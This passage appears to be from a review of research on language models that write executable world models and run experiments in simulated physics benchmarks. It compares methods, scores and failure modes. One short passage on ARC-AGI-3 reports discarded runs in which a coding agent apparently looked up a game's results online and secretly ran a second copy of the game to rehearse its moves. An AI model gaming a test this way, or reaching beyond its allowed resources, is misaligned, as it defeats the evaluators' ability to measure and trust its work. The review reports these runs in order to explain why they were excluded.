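Repairing one program over and over can lead to a dead end, so WorldCoder keeps all its earlier attempts. It chooses the next one to repair partly at random, and favours programs that fit more of the data or have had few repairs. Dainese and colleagues organise the attempts as a tree and search it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. At each step, the search can ask the language model to do one of three things:

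- generate: keep the opening lines of a program and write the rest afresh;
- improve: explain one wrong prediction and rewrite the program;
- fix: repair a program that crashed, using its error message.

It scores every program by its accuracy on the recorded transitions:

A = average of (⅓ if the state is right + ⅓ if the reward is right + ⅓ if the end signal is right)

The search returns often to branches with high scores but also tries neglected ones. A program that crashes would score zero, so the search gives it a high temporary score and allows up to three attempts to fix it. When the researchers removed this fix step, the average accuracy of Llama 3's programs fell from 38% to 21% on the harder two-thirds of their benchmark, a larger drop than when they removed either of the other steps.

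The benchmark consists of 18 standard reinforcement learning environments, most with ten recorded runs of at most 100 steps. With ten calls to GPT-4 Turbo, tree search averaged 91% accuracy on the six environments where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, compared with 87% for a reimplementation of WorldCoder's method. The error ranges overlap almost completely. On the twelve environments with continuous actions, such as motor torques, tree search reached 40% and WorldCoder's method 24%. These accuracies come from the same transitions that guided the repairs, so they don't measure how well the programs would do on new ones.

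The choice of search method may matter less with better language models. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write programs for board games. For games without hidden information, adding each failed test to one long conversation worked about as well as tree search.

### Noise and hidden information

WorldCoder and the tree search both assume that the environment is deterministic and that the agent sees all of it. Their tests require this because they allow only one right answer for each transition. If a ball sometimes bounces left and sometimes right, even the true rules will fail some exact-match tests, and a language model that tries to fix every failure will write rules to explain chance events.

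Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the exact prediction with a probability, and replace the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each small program, or expert, states one law, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The world model multiplies their predictions:

p(next observation | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × … × pₙ^θₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability according to expert i, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. The language model writes ordinary code without probabilities. The system then spreads a little probability over values other than the one the code predicts. An expert whose condition does not apply treats every value as equally likely.

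For example, suppose a player can move at −2, 0 or 2 pixels per frame. One expert, with a weight of 1, applies when the player presses "left" and gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another, with a weight of 2, applies when the player touches a wall and gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the player presses "left" against a wall, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Scaling these to add up to one gives a probability of about 88% that the player stops.

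An optimiser chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, and the system deletes experts with very low weights, so a faulty law can lose its influence without anyone repairing it. The experts also take the whole history as input instead of only the present frame. A rule about how long the player has been falling can therefore count the frames, and nobody has to add a hidden "time in the air" variable to all the other experts.

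Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, each with a demonstration of under a minute. Their world model for Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and let the player fly around the map. A planner using the larger model collected the game's first key, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed to do in 20 million steps. In Pong, their method lost by about 12 points on average and WorldCoder lost by 17, while the reinforcement-learning algorithm eventually won by 17. The researchers had to adapt an object detector by hand for each game, so the programs received positions and velocities instead of pixels.

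In card games, the rules may be certain while the cards are unknown. Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini the written rules of ten games and five recorded matches of each, and it wrote a program for each game. For games with hidden information, it also wrote an inference function, which guesses the full history of play, including the deal, from what one player has seen. To pass the test, the guessed history must reproduce that player's observations when run through the game program. This test works even when the recorded matches never reveal the hidden cards. It shows that a guess is possible but not that it is likely, so a function that always gave the opponent the same rare hand could pass.

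Gemini wrote a correct program for each of the five fully visible games, and a planner using it played about as well as one using the real game code. In nine of the ten games overall, a planner using Gemini's programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. The planner ran 1,000 simulations before every move, so much of the advantage probably comes from search, which Gemini did not have when playing directly.

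The clearest failure was gin rummy, whose program still got at least a fifth of held-out transitions wrong after 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's complicated, multi-stage scoring. The program did better than Gemini mainly because Gemini played so badly.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) also uses training data without hidden states. During play, its agent keeps several guesses about the hidden state and plans over all of them. In a partly hidden environment, some actions are worth taking only for the information they give, and the agent did best when its planner placed extra value on exploring. A comparable system that had seen the hidden states in training did best without this bonus.

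### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players start without knowing the rules, the goal or what the actions do. Every action counts towards the score, so a program in which the agent can try moves without affecting the score looks especially useful. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, and 100 roughly means that the agent was as efficient as people on every level. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1.

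Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a coding agent write each game's rules in Python and check them against every frame it had recorded. The agent plans inside the program. A separate tool then carries out the plan in the real game, compares each new frame with the prediction, and stops at the first difference. The agent therefore wastes few actions on a wrong rule and learns exactly where the program failed. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games.

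Rodionov had to discard some earlier runs because of loopholes. In one run, the agent appears to have found a game's results online. In another, it seems to have started a second copy of the game and tried its moves there, using the real game as its world model.

Later systems varied the design. *OPINE-World* (2026) combines a program with notes in plain language and statistical beliefs about what each type of object does, and uses the beliefs to decide what to explore. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets the agent decide whether it needs a program. The table shows average scores on the public games.

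| System | Language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rodionov | GPT-5.4 | 41.3 |
| Rodionov | GPT-5.5 | 58.1 |
| *OPINE-World* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels with 61% fewer actions than the human baseline. Better use of programs cannot explain all of the rise from 41 to 100, since the language models improved too. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a component study, separates some of the causes. Lehmann and colleagues report that agents required to check their programs against the record came first in all four of the study's comparisons, but also used the most computing. Requiring agents only to maintain a program did not always help.

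In a November 2026 update, Lehmann and colleagues tested four newer language models in four arrangements, ranging from no program to automatic repair after every failed prediction. Every combination scored at least 98.7 on average, including those without a program, so a written world model is no longer necessary for success in games of this difficulty. However, the GPT-6.2 models needed fewer actions when they had a program, and the Claude models needed fewer with automatic repair. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100 for about $31 of computing, whereas the run with Claude Opus 5 less than four months earlier had cost about $2,986.

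### Accurate programs that lead to bad plans

In the first version of their study, Lehmann and colleagues found that, with Claude Opus 4.8, automatic repair gave programs that matched the recorded transitions much more closely, but the agent scored 83.1, compared with 88.5 when it could choose when to ask for a program. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their explanation is that a program can reproduce how things move without identifying the goal, and that an agent can waste effort on details irrelevant to its next action.

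Dainese and colleagues had run into a related problem. Their programs often failed to predict the end of an episode, which is rare in the data but is often when the reward comes. In a grid game about fighting monsters, a planner using a program that was 71% accurate achieved only 31% of the possible improvement over random play. With more calls, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a perfect program, and the planner achieved the full improvement.

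Some errors harm planning much more than others. Piriyakulkij and colleagues added constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes in Montezuma's Revenge. Accuracy rose only from 30% to 31% of frames, but successful plans rose from two to five in nine attempts.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) tests DeepMind's approach and concludes that accuracy on randomly played games does not show that a program is good enough to use for choosing moves. One reason is that random play can miss errors in rare rules. If a rule matters in one random transition in 1,000, a program without it is 99.9% accurate, and a test of 500 transitions has about a 61% chance of missing the error. A planner is much more likely to encounter the error because it searches for the most rewarding sequence of moves. If the program wrongly allows a winning move, a thorough search will find that move and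 choose it.

Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. Lehrach and colleagues drew their held-out transitions partly from matches between competent planners, because these reach positions that random players rarely reach. Rodionov's agent repeatedly rewrites its program to replace special cases with general rules. In the Sokoban example, "a box cannot move into a wall" and "a box cannot move into another box" would become "a box cannot move into anything solid", which also covers solid objects the agent has not yet encountered. Simpler rules often generalise better, but they can still be wrong, and only new observations can reveal the error.

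A written description of an environment can supply information that is missing from the data. Dainese and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo ten runs of the monster game, all of which ended in defeat. The program it wrote still predicted the reward for winning correctly, because the description included that reward.

### Familiar games and recalled code

Sokoban, Connect Four and cart-pole all have many public implementations, so a language model might write a correct program largely from memory. Dainese and colleagues noticed that some generated programs contained the same constants as the published code, although the logic differed. Recall helps someone who only wants a working simulator, but it makes it harder to tell whether the method would work in an unfamiliar environment.

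Tang and colleagues point out that the language model also knew Sokoban when it chose moves directly, and still played badly. This shows that knowing the game is not enough to play it well, but the model could still have written the program from memory. In a better test, they added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned this rule and used the teleporters to solve levels faster. However, it had to discover only one new mechanism in an otherwise familiar game.

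Lehrach and colleagues invented four of their ten games. Gemini cannot have seen code for these, but it received the full rules, so the experiment tests whether it can translate rules into code more than whether it can discover them. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of discovery because it supplies no rules. Rodionov also removed the names of the benchmark and its games from everything the agent could read. Newer models' training data could still have included the public games. The benchmark's creators describe those 25 games as an easier demonstration set and keep private games for claims about generalisation.

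### Continuous motion and contact

A few results from Dainese and colleagues' benchmark show how differently the method performs on moving bodies. Returns are scaled so that random actions score 0 and a planner using the real environment scores 1. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the programs.

| Environment | Runs on MuJoCo | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking (a grid) | No | 1.00 | 0.98 |
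| CartPole | No | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Inverted pendulum | Yes | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Yes | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) | Yes | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The state, the reward and the end signal each count for a third of the accuracy score, so a program that gets every state and reward wrong can still score 0.33 by correctly predicting that the episode continues. The programs for the hopper and the half-cheetah probably predicted almost no states correctly.

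Continuous motion alone does not explain these failures, because GPT-4 Turbo reproduced CartPole perfectly. CartPole and the inverted pendulum are nearly the same system, a pole hinged to a sliding cart, and neither depends on collisions. But CartPole's motion follows from a few well-known formulas with published constants, while the inverted pendulum runs on MuJoCo, which the generated programs could not call. To match MuJoCo's output, GPT-4 Turbo would have needed the exact masses, the damping and the engine's method of advancing time, and it had no good way to find them. Walking robots also make contact with the ground, so the program for the hopper would have had to replace a contact solver with about 90 lines of Python.

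The robot arm is an exception because its reward depends mostly on how close the fingertip is to a target, so an inexact program can be enough to move the arm in the right direction. Such a program is much less useful for balancing or hopping, where small errors soon lead to a fall.

Coding agents have improved much since these experiments in 2024, but *WorldSolver* found in 2026 that frontier agents still struggled to write the part of a simulator that computes motion. Dainese and colleagues suggested letting the programs call a physics engine, so that the language model only has to write what the engine lacks, as in the system by Liang and colleagues.

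Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers*, divide the work further. They look for a material's constitutive law, the equation that gives the internal stress for a given deformation. The evidence is a recording of how thousands of particles of the material moved. A differentiable simulator handles everything except this law. The search has two levels:

- outer level: the language model proposes the form of the law, E, and says which constants in it are adjustable;
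- inner level: for that form, the simulator's gradients find the constants θ that minimise the reconstruction error L(E, θ).

The next prompt includes the five best laws so far and the results of the inner level, including how the error fell during fitting. GPT-4 then writes 16 new proposals. It writes four at a low randomness setting, which keeps them close to the earlier laws, and twelve at a higher one. The search ends after five rounds and costs about $10.

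The table compares the full method with a version in which GPT-4 also chose the constants.

| Material to recover | Error, constants from GPT-4 | Error, constants from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear elastic solid | 90.2 | 0.00005 |
| Plastic solid | 517 | 0.21 |
| Granular material | 83.6 | 0.06 |
| Slightly compressible fluid | 68.4 | 0.000000000001 |

These very large differences are consistent with the finding of Qiu and colleagues that language models choose good directions but poor step sizes. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the inner level runs the simulator many times for each proposal. But those extra runs require no more paid calls to the language model, which is the practical argument for the division.

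To test whether GPT-4 was relying on recall, Ma and colleagues invented a material by mixing the plastic, granular and fluid laws in proportions of 50, 30 and 20%. GPT-4 cannot have memorised this mixture, though it could have known the three separate laws. The method had an error of 0.0013, compared with 89 or more for three other language-model methods that lacked the inner level.

Only some of the results on grids carry over to this kind of problem. Returning failed predictions to the language model and testing a program by acting on its plans work in both settings. But in a grid world, a single mismatch proves that a rule is wrong or missing, and a program without mistakes can predict hundreds of moves ahead. With measured motion, every prediction is slightly off. The error may come from the law, a constant, the time step or the measurement, and small errors grow with each collision.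 The games also supply their states as cells or named objects, and Ma and colleagues had the position of every particle, but a camera pointed at a real object provides neither kind of data.

Continuous data also make it easier for a wrong law to fit perfectly. Suppose a spring resists with 1.1 newtons when stretched by 1 cm and 2.8 newtons when stretched by 2 cm. No value of k makes the simplest law, F = kx, match both measurements, so fitting rules it out. But F = x + 0.1x³ and F = 0.8x + 0.3x² each match both measurements exactly. Measuring the force at 3 cm would distinguish them, because the first law predicts 5.7 newtons and the second 5.1.

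## Language models as experimenters

Telling the two spring laws apart requires someone to think of the right measurement. In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the observations and the language model only had to explain them. In another group of benchmarks, the model must choose what to push, drop or measure in a simulated world before it can answer a question about that world.

Experimenting in a simulator demands more of a language model than solving a textbook problem does. The prompt omits numbers that the answer depends on. The model can't learn some of them just by watching, such as the mass of a coasting ball, so it has to intervene. The best experiment usually depends on the result of the last one.

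A language model can use a simulator to measure the coefficient of static friction, μ, between a block and a ramp. The block stays put until the ramp reaches a critical angle θ, where μ = tan θ. A model that knows only that θ lies between 0 and 45 degrees might first try 22.5 degrees. If the block slides, the model tries 11.25 degrees next, and if it stays put, 33.75. Each test halves the remaining range, so after five tests the range is 1.4 degrees wide. If the true μ is 0.4, the tangent of the middle angle in that range is within about 4% of it.

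### PhysMent and its budgets

Chan and colleagues built PhysMent to test language models as experimenters in the MuJoCo simulator. Its 105 scenes cover undergraduate mechanics, from falling balls to ladders and spinning disks. In each round, the language model writes its reasoning and one or more commands, then reads the results. Some of the 26 commands add objects to the scene, join them or reveal hidden ones. Each run has a limit of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds, which the model is told, and a run that ends without an answer counts as wrong. A numerical answer must be within 5% of the correct value.

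The table shows the percentage of scenes that each model answered correctly.

| Model | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4 | 37.1 | 46.7 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| GLM-5 | 46.7 | 37.7 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 42.3 | 40.5 |
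| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 27.6 |

More rounds greatly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K-2.5, but GPT-5.5 stayed near 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 near 40%. Chan and colleagues suggest that extra rounds can lead strong models to second-guess a correct answer or clutter the prompt with needless experiments. The evidence for this is weak. Each scene counts for about one percentage point, so GPT-5.5's decline between 5 and 15 rounds amounts to three scenes. GLM-5 dropped nine points and then gained eleven, which gives an idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

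PhysMent's efficiency scores suggest a simpler explanation. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 used about 35% of its rounds and GPT-5.5 about 46%, so a larger budget mostly gave them rounds they did not use. Kimi K-2.5 used about 80%, and probably ran out of rounds on many scenes when it had only five. This does not explain the results for GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5, which also used more than 70% of their rounds but gained little or nothing from a larger budget.

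### Long procedures and several concepts

Chan and colleagues call a scene hard if the reference solution takes more than three interventions and later interventions depend on the results of earlier ones. They separately count the physical concepts in each scene. Some of the best scores were on easy scenes with one concept, where GPT-5.5 scored 80.6%. On the 15 standard hard scenes with one concept, GPT-5.5 scored 36.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 25.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15.0%, and the other four models scored below 7%. Chan and colleagues conclude that long experimental procedures limit the models more than difficult physics does.

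If that conclusion is right, models should also score low on hard scenes with several concepts, since these require long procedures too. Yet on the standard versions of these scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.5 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.3%. None of the seven models scored lower on them than on the easy scenes with several concepts. Chan and colleagues reply that procedure and concepts are independent kinds of difficulty, but this does not explain why adding concepts to a long procedure would raise scores.

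The high scores in the hard, multi-concept group may instead come from remembered formulas. One published scene in the group asks for the period of a pendulum 2 metres long, and another asks for the rotational energy of a disk whose mass, radius and speed are given in the question. A model can answer both without experimenting. If many scenes in the group are like this, the high scores are weak evidence of skill at experimenting.

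The researchers also measured groundedness, the share of numerical statements in a model's reasoning that match a value returned by an earlier command. GLM-5 had the highest score (0.744) but ranked fourth in average accuracy, one place behind DeepSeek R1, which had the lowest (0.514). Chan and colleagues infer that DeepSeek R1 relied more on prior knowledge. Among these seven models, higher groundedness was not associated with higher accuracy. This is less surprising if many scenes can be solved with formulas alone.

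### The ramp and other failures

Chan and colleagues illustrate six recurring failures with one run each. The first failure is premature submission. DeepSeek R1 had five rounds to find a block's coefficient of static friction from the angle at which the block starts to slide. The block was 0.5 m above the ramp's reference point and 2.0 m away from it along one axis, so DeepSeek R1 divided 0.5 by 2.0 and got μ = 0.25. It then ran the simulation for half a second as a check. In the second round, it included the block's 0.6 m sideways offset, which corrected the distance to 2.088 m, and submitted 0.24.

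This ratio describes the block's starting position, which need not be related to the angle at which the block begins to slide. Even the ramp's true angle would have given only a limit on μ. If the block slides, μ is below the tangent of that angle, and if it stays, μ is at least that high. DeepSeek R1 had done one test of the kind the halving method repeats, and it had three rounds left.

The model may not have been able to do the intended experiment. None of the 26 commands sets an object's tilt directly, so the model would have had to turn the ramp with a torque, if the ramp could move at all. The published example also gives the correct answer as the formula tan θ, without a number.

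The other five failures were:

| Failure | What the model did | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little simulated time | Qwen 3.5 failed to set a pendulum swinging, simulated 0.1 seconds and calculated a period of 2.843 s from the formula. | 2.837 s |
| Wrong answer format | GLM-5 could not get a platform to spin in 45 commands. It calculated that moving two masses inwards would make the platform turn 1.05 times as fast. | 2, an object's number |
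| Confused object numbers | GLM-5 had to say which of two ropes had the higher tension, and correctly chose the second rope, object 4. | 2, the mass below that rope |
| Wrong parameter | GPT-5.5 had to find the energy of a 2 kg disk. It used the simulator's value for the mass, 3.14 kg, and got 19.6 J. | 12.5 J |
| Trusting the simulator over theory | Kimi K-2.5 pushed two blocks equally hard. It reported that the high-friction block went further, as it had in the simulation. | The low-friction block |

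The pendulum answer is within the 5% tolerance, so it would pass even though the experiment failed. In the other four cases, the benchmark is at least partly at fault. The platform did not spin because of a fault in the scene, and the stored answer to the question about ropes is a mass. In the last two cases, the stored answer contradicts the simulation, although PhysMent is designed so that the physics engine determines the correct answer. The two blocks had the wrong friction values in the scene file. Kimi K-2.5 identified its result as physically odd but still reported it, which is arguably what an experimenter should do.

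### How far to trust PhysMent's scores

Faults like these make small differences between models hard to interpret. The grading adds to the problem because, apart from numbers within the tolerance, PhysMent accepts only text that appears in the stored answer, so "object_2" fails if that answer is "2". Chan and colleagues therefore defined four kinds of acceptable mismatch and changed 150 results from fail to pass, about 5% of the 2,940 runs across seven models and four budgets. The changes affected 33 of the 105 scenes.

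Most of the groups with hidden or newly created objects contain only five scenes, so Claude Opus 4.7's 100% on hard, multi-concept scenes with hidden objects is based on five questions. The category scores also don't match the overall scores for four models. Weighted by the number of scenes, DeepSeek R1's category scores average about 32%, but its reported accuracy is 48.5%. GLM-5, Kimi K-2.5 and Qwen 3.5 have gaps of 13 to 15 points. Even if all 150 changed grades belonged to these four models, they would account for an average of only 9 points per model.

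Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 37 points is too large to attribute easily to these problems, so PhysMent is reasonable evidence that a bigger budget can help some models a great deal. Its scores are a poor basis for ranking the models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since.

### Taking away the labels

PhysMent's scenes mostly follow familiar mechanics, so a remembered formula can often replace an experiment. One way to prevent this is to hide what the quantities mean. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 physics problems into hidden equations. The language model must find the equation by choosing input values and receiving the output, up to 100 times. The environment calculates each output from the equation, without a physics engine.

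The researchers posed each problem with four different amounts of information. A pendulum problem, for example, might come with a full description of the apparatus, or only with inputs called var_1 and var_2. In the second case, the model would have to notice that quadrupling var_1 doubles the output, and infer that the output varies with its square root. The table shows the share of problems solved.

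| Information in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of the problem | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Meanings and names of the variables | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Names of the variables | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| Anonymous variables | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

With the full description, a model can in principle derive the equation without experiments, so the first row measures derivation as much as discovery. The last row is a closer measure of discovery, and its scores are about half as high. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini partly made up for missing information by experimenting more. On the problems it solved, o4-mini ran an average of 7 experiments with the full description and 20 with anonymous variables. Without the full description, neither model solved any problem with ten or more variables.

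On some other problems, a model succeeded only when it had less information. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not use prior knowledge consistently. Chance may explain some of these cases, but a familiar description could also lead a model to settle on a standard equation before testing it.

### Changing the laws

Even with anonymous variables, the hidden equation still comes from ordinary physics. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the equations themselves, altering operators or exponents in 12 known laws to produce 108 new ones. If gravity fell with the cube of distance, for instance, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. A model would have to measure the force to detect this change, and two measurements would be enough.

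Each altered law appears alone and inside two larger systems, which makes 324 tasks. In the larger systems, the model is given the other equations and must infer the hidden one from the outputs of the whole system. Another language model judges whether the submitted equation has the right form, ignoring the values of constants. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts in 98.3% of cases.

GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the laws overall, including 90.3% of the easiest and 40.3% of the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 96.5% of the easiest but only 16.7% of the hardest. The three models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4.1, scored below 10% overall. These results are good evidence that 2025 reasoning models could discover simple laws they could not have memorised. They had much more trouble when the law was one part of a system.

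Measurement noise also reduced accuracy, by 12 to 16% for GPT-5-mini even at the lowest of four noise levels (0.0001). Real measurements always contain noise, but later studies often leave it out. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), for example, tests newer models on all of NewtonBench's tasks without noise.

Giving the models a Python interpreter raised the scores of weak ones and lowered those of strong ones. GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, because code did the arithmetic that the model did poorly. GPT-5-mini's fell from 53.1% to 48.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues argue that strong models use code to fit an early equation to the data and stop when the fit is good enough, before considering alternatives. GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code for fitting, compared with 26% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash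 also used fewer exploratory phrases such as "what if" once it had the interpreter. The researchers describe the link between fewer such phrases and lower scores as suggestive, since counting phrases cannot show what caused the lower scores.

### Choosing when to look

Astronomers cannot move the stars they study, but they can choose when to observe them. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tests how an agent makes this choice, using simulated pairs of stars that orbit each other. The benchmark has 50 tasks, such as finding a star's mass or top speed, which make 206 problems when applied to different pairs. In one setting the agent receives the complete record of the stars' positions, and in the other it may request their positions at up to 100 moments.

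OpenAI's o4-mini solved 73.9% of the tasks with the complete record and 49.4% with a limited budget of observations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 39.5% to 21.5%. Both scores dropped even though marking was more lenient with the budget, allowing errors of up to 70% on some tasks instead of 5%. The models left most of the budget unused. On average, o4-mini requested 33 observations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 24 and GPT-4o 12. Koblischke and colleagues found that agents tended to stop once they had a plausible answer, without checking it.

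The value of planning is clearest on an elongated orbit, where a star moves fastest during a brief close approach. The agent sees only positions, so it estimates speed by dividing the distance between two observed positions by the time between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried one such task twice, with 40 observations each time. In the first run, it observed the star at widely spaced times, noted when it seemed fastest and sampled that period more closely, which gave an answer that was 2% off.

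In the second run, the model did not keep track of those times. When it spaced its observations more closely, its speed estimates rose because they became more accurate, but it took the rise as a sign that it was approaching the peak. It kept observing a slow part of the orbit and ended up 45% off. Both runs used the same model and number of observations, so only the choice of when to observe can explain the difference.

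Some of the simulated pairs of stars obey an altered law of gravity, in which the force is proportional to 1/r^(2+α), with α set to 0.03, for example. o4-mini consistently found α when it was given the complete record of observations, but not when it had to choose a limited number of them itself. An expert came within 1.7% of the correct value with 70 carefully planned observations. The model could therefore do the analysis, but could not reliably gather the data for it. Other mistakes came from unwarranted assumptions. GPT-4o assumed a value for a mass in 33% of its incorrect solutions, compared with 5% of its correct ones.

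These models are now old. A newer benchmark, *MaD Physics* (2026), covers three kinds of physical system and adds a trade-off between the cost and quality of each observation.

### Noticing that something is odd

All these benchmarks give the model a question to answer. The LongChang benchmark, from *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), only tells the model to explore a simulated room containing a few balls and boxes and report what it learns. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law is different; in one of these, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly. The model can push, throw and carry objects, and can design its own instruments, which become part of the MuJoCo simulation.

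A run counts as a discovery if the model describes the altered law correctly and its experiments support everything in its report. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and eleven other models never did. GPT-6-Astra often found only part of a law. In one room, for example, it showed that two red balls attract each other, but did not establish how the force depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

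The gap in experimental skill between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra may be smaller than their headline scores indicate. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, close to GPT-6-Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the test for evidence. It explored for twice as long as GPT-6-Astra, and a longer report may contain more claims that can fail. The judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, is an OpenAI model like GPT-6-Astra and might give higher scores to a related model's writing.

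GPT-6-Astra's successful runs include some well-chosen experiments. In one room, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red.

In another room, a red ball that normally drifted north stopped for a while after any push. When GPT-6-Astra observed the ball start moving again, it postponed its planned test and measured how long the pause lasted. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed similar behavior but continued with its plan.

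Models also reported laws that did not exist. Yang and colleagues rejected 36% of the reports from the one room with ordinary physics for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. For instance, DeepSeek's model concluded that a grey tile was slippery because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could have caused the difference.

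### When more experiments help

Yang and colleagues tested separately how the turn limit, the task description and the ability to build instruments affected GPT-6-Astra's discovery rate. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, as the rate went from 16.7% to 14.3%. The model used about 40 turns under either limit and sometimes stopped with questions unresolved. When it was told that the laws might be different and given a clue about the room, the rate rose to 28.6% and it used fewer turns. Without the ability to build instruments, the rate fell to 4.8%. Each condition had only about 42 runs, so the differences are rough, but they suggest that knowing what to look for and being able to measure it mattered more than the number of turns.

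A larger budget can help a model that is still making progress when its rounds run out, as Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently was, but not one that stops early because it treats the task as finished. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 in PhysMent and the agents in Gravity-Bench fit this pattern, since they all stopped well before their limits. More sampling also did not always help SIMPACT's robot planner.

A model can also make many measurements that add little information. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) gives part of the work on NewtonBench to an ordinary program. The program first varies one input at a time and estimates how strongly the output depends on each. The language model then proposes up to five equations, and the program chooses inputs for which they give different predictions. With the two spring laws from earlier, the program would avoid 2 cm, where both predict 2.8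 newtons, and might pick 10 cm, where one predicts 110 newtons and the other 38. Finally, the language model writes the law from a fresh prompt that contains the measurements and any draft equation but omits most of the earlier discussion.

On medium-difficulty tasks with a Python interpreter, GPT-4.1 averaged 43.0 measurements alone and 8.9 with this procedure. Its average prediction error fell from 0.626 to 0.149 on a logarithmic scale. The share of laws with the right form improved less, from 37.5% to 43.1%. GPT-4.1 is an old and fairly weak model, so a newer one might gain less from the procedure.

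Mandve and Fernando also tried choosing the later measurements at random. With GPT-4.1 and the interpreter, random choice recovered 11 of 24 laws. Two methods that chose measurements based on disagreement recovered 10 each, though with lower prediction errors. Choosing by disagreement therefore cannot account for most of the improvement in this experiment. Unlike the runs where GPT-4.1 worked alone, the procedure also limited each later batch to four measurements and gave the model automatic estimates of the exponents. Each of these differences could have reduced the number of measurements, but the study did not test them separately.

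## Robots that rehearse actions in a simulator

A language model can experiment freely in a simulator because it can reset the scene after every failure. The scene can't be reset this way when a robot arm knocks over a real bottle, so it makes sense to try the action in simulation first. The real trial that follows also tests the simulator, because MuJoCo only approximates the physics of contact.

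SIMPACT, a robot planner by Liu and colleagues, appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026. It builds each simulation from a single picture and uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write plans for an arm with a two-fingered gripper. The model revises the plans after seeing simulated results. SIMPACT needs no training on the tasks.

### From one image to a simulation

The picture is an RGB-D image, which records a colour and a distance from the camera for every pixel. It comes with a written instruction, such as to push a white carton into line with two others. SIMPACT then sets up the simulation:

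1. Gemini names the objects that matter, and a segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each one.
2. Gemini chooses a physics engine to suit the material. MuJoCo simulates rigid objects, a second engine simulates stiff materials that bend, and a third simulates soft materials that can split or merge.
3. For a rigid object, another model guesses the complete three-dimensional shape, including the hidden back, and a further one finds its position and orientation. For a soft object, SIMPACT fills the space between the visible surface and the table with particles.
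4. Gemini guesses the physical parameters. Rigid objects need a mass, a friction value and a centre of mass, and soft ones need values such as stiffness and density.

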